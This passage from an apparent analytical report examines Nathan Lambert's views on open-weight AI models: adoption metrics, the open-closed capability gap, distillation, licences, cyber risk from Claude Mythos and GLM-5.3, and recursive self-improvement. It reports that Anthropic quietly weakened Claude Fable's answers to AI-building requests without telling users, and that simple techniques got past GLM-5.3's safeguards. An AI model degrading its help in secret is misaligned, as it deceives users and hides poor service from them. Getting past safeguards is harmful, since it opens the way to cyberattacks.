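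The Chinese lead in downloads comes mostly from Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for 942 million of the Chinese total. All the other Chinese developers together had fewer than a third as many downloads as the American developers. The lead on OpenRouter is spread across more companies. In January 2026 DeepSeek had 31 per cent of use there, and Xiaomi had 27 per cent with a model released the month before.

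### What a download count misses

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download. Software developers often write automated tests that fetch a small model each time they run, which can add thousands of downloads without anyone putting the model to use. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of the downloads in the report. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had about as many downloads as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined.

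Lambert and Brand try to correct for size with a Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model with others in its size class at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-highest count in its size class after t days

For example, Qwen3.5-4B scored about 7 because it had 166,000 downloads after a week, while the tenth-placed model of its size had 24,000. Some American models do very well by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still scored about 20 after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout. The metric makes large models easier to compare, but any automated downloads in the original counts still affect the scores.

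Downloads can also understate use, because a company may download a model once and then run it privately for millions of customers. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. This use adds little to download counts, and it adds nothing to Alibaba's revenue because Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the models.

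The regional figures are based on where a model's developer has its headquarters. Lambert told a reader on Interconnects that Hugging Face does not offer downloads by the user's location, so the figures cannot show how many Americans use Chinese models. A separate study, described in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, also put China ahead, with 44 per cent of downloads of popular new models against 28 per cent for the United States. But it too used Hugging Face data, so it could have the same errors. OpenRouter's figures and the counts of derivatives are better evidence of the trend, since automated testing should affect them much less.

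### How far behind open models are

Lambert measures the gap between open and closed models in months. He takes an open model's score on a broad benchmark and checks how long ago a closed model first reached it. In April 2026 he put the gap at 6 to 18 months.

Government evaluators soon had better evidence from GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released that June. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The research group Epoch AI has calculated an average for the best open models since January 2026.

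| Evaluator | What it tested | Closed model with similar results | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, separate cyber skills | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, overall | Various | 4 months |

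Most of these results are at or below the bottom of Lambert's range. CAISI gave the longest recent estimate in April, when it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind. By December Lambert was putting Chinese models four to six months behind, so the upper half of his April range now looks much too pessimistic about open models.

Lambert's main point in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) is that a single figure for the gap between open and closed models hides large differences between tasks. CAISI's results support this. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of fixing software, they scored 75.3 and 81. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Lambert thinks the leading Chinese labs focus slightly more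 on benchmarks than the leading American ones do, though he calls it naive to explain their progress that way. In his experience, the Chinese labs' models are strong but less robust. For example, he has to start afresh more often in long sessions.

Changing the benchmark can quickly change the measured gap between open and closed models. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it ranked about fourth among all models on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Days later, Artificial Analysis replaced the tests in its index with harder ones, including more scientific work, and eight closed models then ranked above Kimi. Lambert, writing in *Interconnects*, thought the old index had made open models look better than they were. He also warned that the new one could miss the routine work for which companies would want a cheap open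 model, and he disliked its use of private tests because outsiders can't find mistakes in them.

Lambert expects the best closed models to pull ahead overall, even though open models keep catching up on established tests. In an April 2026 post on Interconnects, he wrote that open models will not keep up in every area, though he was surprised that the closed labs' much larger budgets had not already widened the gap. He argues that the tasks labs compete on keep changing. Public code gave everyone plenty of data to train models to program, but the next tasks are in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where the data is private and good tests are hard to build. Leading American companies pay very large sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to score the result. Followers can often buy these environments later at a steep discount, but by then the leaders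 are using newer ones.

This prediction is hard to test, partly because those newer fields have few good measurements. Lambert made one that is easier to check in October 2026, when he said he expected the leading open labs to improve substantially on the new index with their next major models, within two or three months.

### Distillation and the Chinese labs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission, and some call it a "distillation attack". Lambert considers that term overblown and sees the issue as a policy question about who may use a company's service and what they may do with the answers. He accepts that distillation helps, but thinks people who treat it as the main reason for Chinese progress overlook training environments, which matter a great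 deal to current methods and which Chinese labs can buy or build themselves.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China take the opposite view, writing in a joint report published on 20 November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. They cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect outputs. These findings are evidence that extraction happened, but measuring how much it helped would require training similar models with and without the extracted data. Neither Lambert nor the committees have published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

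Lambert visited several Chinese labs in 2026 and wrote about their research culture and engineering priorities. He thinks highly of how they compete with the West. In November he quoted Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, as saying that Moonshot's staff are probably as skilled as their American counterparts but have far less computing power. American export controls on advanced chips are meant to maintain that shortage. If Patel is right, the controls restrict what Moonshot lacks most, while stopping distillation would leave its own research ability intact.

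### New American models and the problem of paying for them

American companies returned to open models in late 2026. Meta released open weights again in October, the start-up Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small on 5 November, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, months after shutting its own advanced AI lab. In *Podcast #21*, Lambert (2026) put Ergo at about 38 on the new Artificial Analysis index, compared with the low 40s for Kimi K3.1 Pro. He calculated that Ergo was six months behind the best closed models. Earlier American open models had been eight or nine months behind, so he thought Ergo might mark "a very big change".

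Many of the new models have licences that set conditions for large users. After DeepSeek released R1 under a permissive licence in 2025, other developers did the same, but several now want a share of the money that large users make. Meta's Muse Spark Open requires companies that sell access to it to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. MiniMax M3 has a threshold of $20 million a year, and Ergo also has a revenue-sharing licence. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion. Brand called the trend "two steps backwards" and doubted that Ergo could earn enough to matter to a company as rich as Amazon. Lambert wanted to know whether such licences bring in any money, because that will help decide whether they last.

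The licences respond to a problem that Lambert has not seen anyone solve. A company that gives away its weights lets rivals sell access to the model, so it may earn too little to train the next one. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026), he argued that open models should eventually make AI a cheap commodity, as many firms compete to run the same model. A shortage of chips has so far prevented this. Anthropic and OpenAI buy so much capacity that smaller firms struggle to get any, and those that do can charge high margins. While the shortage lasts, he expects closed companies to have the advantage because they operate on a larger scale and can fit their models, data centres and chips together. He sees more promise in businesses that want to own a model and train it on their own data, but nobody knows how large that market is, and he can't measure the most valuable uses because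 they run on private systems.

Until the market matures, open models depend on companies with other reasons to pay for them. Nvidia has one of the best reasons, because if a few AI companies dominate, they can design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had funded open models generously and defended them in public, so Lambert called his resignation in November 2026 a major setback and thought the funding would very likely dry up. The first few weeks went better than he feared. Amazon released Ergo, and on 1 December Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super would follow in early 2027. But both companies must have planned these models well before Huang left, so the models are weak evidence of what anyone will fund next.

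Lambert has also become less confident that money is enough. In 2025 the ATOM Project asked mainly for labs and chips. By November 2026 he agreed with Patel that talent is the harder problem, because most of the best researchers already work at a few closed companies. He wrote that even an organization with billions of dollars and solid people might fail.

### The House chairs' warning

The House committees share Lambert's wish for strong American open models, and "Build the American Alternative" heads their list of recommendations. They disagree with him about how dangerous it is to use Chinese models in the meantime. Their Republican chairs compare these models to Huawei telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They warn that Chinese models could become deeply embedded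 in American businesses, behave in ways that ordinary tests miss and spread dangerous hacking abilities. They treat the new licence terms as a sign that China has begun to profit from this dependence.

The committees found more use of Chinese models than Lambert's earlier comments implied. In May 2025 Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that people vastly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek. But DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The committees looked closely at only three companies, all known to use Chinese models, so many others may still avoid them. Even so, Lambert's 2025 observation is no longer a good guide to what large American technology companies will do.

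The comparison with Huawei fits some risks better than others. If a company already runs a model on its own servers under a permissive licence, the developer cannot withdraw it or raise its price. The model could still be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system would take six months. The company would also depend on the developer for improved versions, which might come with stricter terms or not come at all.

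Lambert worries that a single major cyberattack using a Chinese open-weight model could lead the government to suddenly cut American companies off from such models, which he considers bad policy. That is one reason he welcomed Ergo, which gives companies a competitive model from an American supplier before any ban forces them to look for one.

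## His arguments and forecasts on AI risk and policy

Lambert accepts that AI is dangerous in some ways. He expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and in his interview with JS Denain of Epoch AI, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), he took it as common ground that AI carries "very real risks". But he opposes general restrictions on open models based on a catastrophe that nobody has described in detail, and he wants fears about open models to be specific enough to check.

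Early AI laws and bills used computing power as a stand-in for danger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, used the same figure and a training cost above $100 million to decide which developers had to write safety plans and could face lawsuits over serious harm. Supporters of open models feared that developers would be held responsible for what others did with their weights. California's governor vetoed the bill, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the loudest safety debates of those years put the future of open-source AI in doubt over risks that did not appear when predicted. Such a failed prediction is a reason to be more sceptical of the next predicted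 date, though it doesn't refute the risk itself.

### Why he thinks openness makes AI safer

Lambert's case for open models is partly scientific. In his Harvard lecture, he said he supports them for the sake of research, which he thinks helps safety in the long run. For example, he and his colleagues could show that random rewards improve some Qwen models only because they could download and retrain the models. However, those models were small, so a rule covering only the most capable models would not have stopped the experiments. Lambert's argument is stronger if safety findings from small models fail to hold for large ones, because outside researchers would then need large open models too.

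He also worries about who controls AI. After Anthropic and the US Department of Defense fell out over the use of Anthropic's models in early 2026, Lambert concluded that in the long run a government will want powerful AI to be either under its own control or open to everyone. He thinks open is much safer. A government could also leave powerful AI to private companies and regulate them closely, as in banking or aviation.

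His third argument is that open models help defenders. A company can train one to find holes in its own software without asking anyone's permission. Lambert suspects that most companies would adopt open models faster than attackers, who usually have less money. But defenders have to fix their software and get everyone to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one hole that somebody has missed. Developers also cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them.

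### Claude Mythos and the cost of an attack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). Commentators soon asked what would happen when anyone could download such a model.

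Lambert replied within days in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He argued that an attacker needs a model's weights, a "harness" (the software that gives the model tools) and enough computing power to run it. He guessed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, when the largest open models had about 1 trillion, and that running it might take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these figures were rough. If they were right, governments and well-funded criminals could use an open Mythos, but most people who downloaded it could not.

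He conceded that this scare was better founded than the earlier ones over GPT-2 and GPT-4, because so much of the world's software is easy to attack. He thought cyber abuse might be a "red line" that makes it morally grey to release models above some level of ability. He didn't know how much expert knowledge had gone into Mythos, or how much defenders could repair in a few months of private access. If open models kept up and defences stayed weak, he was willing to consider monitoring, and perhaps regulating, their cyber abilities specifically.

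Lambert's estimate of the cost of running a model as big as Mythos soon became a poor guide to what an attacker would have to spend, because an attacker only needs a model that is as good at hacking. On 14 August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters. That is one twenty-fifth of Lambert's guess for Mythos. The French news site Le Fil IA (2026) adds that in Anthropic's tests a lighter version built a reliable attack on a popular web browser for about the price of a lunch. Lambert had correctly predicted in April that open models would stay fairly close in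 narrow skills based on code.

### Claude Fable 5 and his view of Anthropic

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public. When a question about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation set off its filters, a weaker model answered instead and the user was told. Lambert thought the filters were too sensitive, but he accepted that Anthropic was within its rights and was being consistent.

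For requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic would make Fable less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal workings. It would do this because it didn't want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Willison (2026) noted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

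In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, on Interconnects, Lambert called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". Model builders, himself included, could no longer tell a poor answer from a deliberately weakened one. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter, as it had in other cases, and suspected that the company was partly protecting its lead. Anthropic had switched to a visible filter by 11 June. Lambert credited the company with acting quickly but said the change did not fully restore trust.

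The reversal suggests that the secrecy was not essential to safety. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's motive, since the company had described the policy in the document it published with the model. But that document was 319 pages long, and few users would have read it.

Lambert's opinion of Anthropic is mixed. He called Fable a major technical achievement and clearly the smartest model the public could use, and in November he wrote that closed labs like Anthropic look like some of the greatest businesses ever assembled. But he thinks its leaders have a narrow view of AI and have needlessly antagonized China, developers of open models and then academic researchers. In September he argued that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any fear about AI, and that the step from recent security incidents to human extinction "feels very religious". His argument may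 explain why the fear spreads so easily there, but it doesn't rebut the reasons given for it.

A few days after the Fable dispute, Lambert and Xu (2026) made the case for open models to a general audience in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. Lambert and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, published the piece themselves after several media outlets turned it down. They argue that open-source software has helped Americans to learn, start companies and challenge monopolies, and that AI changes none of this. They also argue that if the United States restricted open models because many are Chinese, other countries would adopt the Chinese ones. On security, they concede that the most capable open models are "worth monitoring", but say that openness generally makes models safer because more people can find and fix their faults.

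This last claim relies on a comparison with ordinary software, which programmers can read line by line. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and most of the models defended in the op-ed are released without their training data. The op-ed is also written with more confidence than Lambert had in April, when he thought the cyber risk might justify special treatment.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

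On 6 October Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more cyberattacks, but that the release would have accelerated existing trouble rather than caused a new kind of disaster. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he thought was equally capable. Anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and he saw little public sign that much had changed.

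The comparison between the two models is sound. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator, found it the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. GLM-5.3 is the more dangerous of the two in one respect, because Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards but failed against Claude models with safeguards in place. They also note that its abilities can help defenders.

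Later that month, developers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which some people called "Black October". Lambert revisited his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely stood by it but said he was nervous and was not a cyber expert. He also said "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software.

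So far, events fit his prediction of an acceleration fairly well. Lambert described an exponential rise in vulnerabilities that would take a long time to level off, and he read news of overstretched security teams as a sign of "the system working". But a count of discovered vulnerabilities does not show how many have been exploited or how many were found with open models. Lambert thinks most of the new ones were found with closed models, though he is very unsure.

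The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains the limited damage differently. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that security testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks so far, and that "we are playing on borrowed time". Lambert also thinks motives matter. He passed on a comparison of criminal hackers to businesses, which rarely abandon a working method just because a new one appears. Such habits can delay attacks, but criminals will have good reason to change them if the new methods pay better.

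Lambert's other reason for calm is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert pointed out that a criminal would still have to set up such a site and get people to visit it. That is an obstacle, but not a large one for experienced criminals. Lawfare, which covers national security, describes a criminal network called SocGholish that was already spreading malware through hacked WordPress sites. The security specialist Joshua Saxe doubts that any single step holds criminals back. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he warns that privately run models could help criminals with many steps at once, so that one person could manage a team of hacking agents.

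Even if GLM-5.3 never causes a disaster, that would be only indirect evidence about Lambert's claim about what an open Mythos would have done in April. By the time Zhipu released GLM-5.3, defenders had spent more than four months using Mythos to find and repair vulnerabilities, a head start they would not have had in April.

It is also unclear whose prediction failed. Lambert said that advocates of restrictions had in effect forecast crippling attacks on a new scale. When he looked for examples, he found the podcaster Rob Wiblin saying that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", but Anthropic had written only that the consequences "could be severe". He replied to critics that what matters is how people hear such warnings. His complaint about public debate is fair, but it doesn't make a cautious forecast wrong.

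By 14 November he was saying that a major hack by a popular Chinese open model was "a matter of when, not if". He and Mowshowitz now nearly agree on that. He still thinks a general ban would do more lasting harm by concentrating power and reducing safety research, and he fears badly written state laws followed by national ones. Lawfare's commentary supports part of this, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to strengthen their defences instead.

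Anthropic does not ask for a ban either. It says governments should require testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, which is not far from the targeted regulation Lambert was willing to consider in April. If a closed model fails the tests, its developer can add filters and keep updating them, but users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so its developer might have to withhold it altogether. A rule that treats both kinds of model alike could therefore still stop the release of the best open ones.

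### Lossy self-improvement

Many forecasts of catastrophe depend on AI improving itself very quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lambert replied that month with the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

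He argued this more fully in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, with each round helping the next. For this to cause an explosion, Lambert says, the models must be able to sustain the process, each round must bring a bigger gain than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He expects AI to become central to AI research but thinks friction will use up much of the gain, so progress would look more linear than exponential.

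The first of his three reasons is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's error on a test, but this does not always make the model more useful, just as a more accurate model of a robot's movements did not always make the robot walk better. In his experience, over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without damaging other skills. The best researchers balance many such goals at once.

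His second reason is that adding more agents helps less and less. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ N)

Here p is the share of the work that can be split up and N is the number of workers. If 90 per cent of a research project can be divided among agents, 10 agents make it about 5 times as fast and 100 agents about 9 times. Even 10,000 agents cannot make it 10 times as fast, because the last tenth still takes as long as before. Lambert thinks the part that cannot be divided consists of the judgement of a few top researchers and the time experiments take to run. He asks how many people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day.

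But the law treats p as fixed, and believers in RSI expect AI to raise it. If AI took over enough of the remaining work to raise p to 99 per cent, the limit would rise from 10 times to 100 times. So the disagreement is largely about whether AI can learn research judgement.

Lambert's third reason is that people will keep deciding who gets expensive computing power, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone. He thinks this will slow progress only slightly, but that it matters to anyone who fears losing control of AI.

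### His forecasts and the evidence since

By September, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were warning that recursive self-improvement might be close. Lambert wondered if they had seen something the public had not, but thought it more likely that they were reacting to working with thousands of agents. Denain told him that the companies' published measurements were enough to take the possibility of imminent runaway progress seriously, but were not strong evidence for it. Lambert agreed closely with a forecast by the researcher Richard Ngo that superintelligence will not arrive within eight years, but progress will be fast enough to make those who predicted it feel right.

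What unsettled him was a podcast in which three researchers discussed current training methods. He agreed with nearly everything they said about the technology, and was then surprised by how soon they expected it to transform work. He had GPT-6 Astra summarize their estimates:

| | AI can do a month of general office work | AI researchers are ten times as productive | AI beats top experts at all computer work |
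|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | About 1 year, unevenly | About 2 years | 3–4 years |
| Beren Millidge | About 3 years | Finds 2 years plausible | About 5 years in the labs' main fields |
| Charlie O'Neill | 1–2 years | 5–10 years | 5–10 years |

Lambert expects AI to make designing and running experiments ten times as fast in the near future, but not forming hypotheses or building intuition. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he thought it reasonable that AI would automate much of the research on initial training within two to three years. He does not expect this to produce economically valuable superhuman abilities outside mathematics and coding. In a talk he described on 30 November, he discussed which of his own projects AI could nearly automate. He and Florian Brand returned to the limits of recursive self-improvement in their podcast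 of 2 December. He has said that a fundamental, imaginative breakthrough by AI would change his mind.

Of the published figures, Denain was most struck by one from OpenAI showing that its researchers were doubling their spending on Codex, its coding agent, every month. He told Lambert that this was some evidence that they get a lot of value from AI, but that part of the rise might come from researchers switching from ChatGPT, whose use the figure didn't include. Lambert would also expect heavy use of coding agents without recursive self-improvement (RSI), since he thinks AI will be superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years.

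He warns against mistaking the effect of more computing power for recursive self-improvement. A company can make large gains by setting thousands of agents to work on problems with measurable answers, and he regards those gains as fairly predictable. He also doubts that AI companies can afford to keep using the same share of their growing computing power for their own research, especially as they plan to go public. Separating the effect of computing power from self-improvement is reasonable, but it makes his forecast harder to test, because he could attribute almost any speed-up to extra computing power.

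The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel agrees with Lambert that current models cannot simply take over office work, but they differ on how much that will change by the end of the decade. Patel had long argued that models' poor ability to learn on the job limits their usefulness. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, for reasons he explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).
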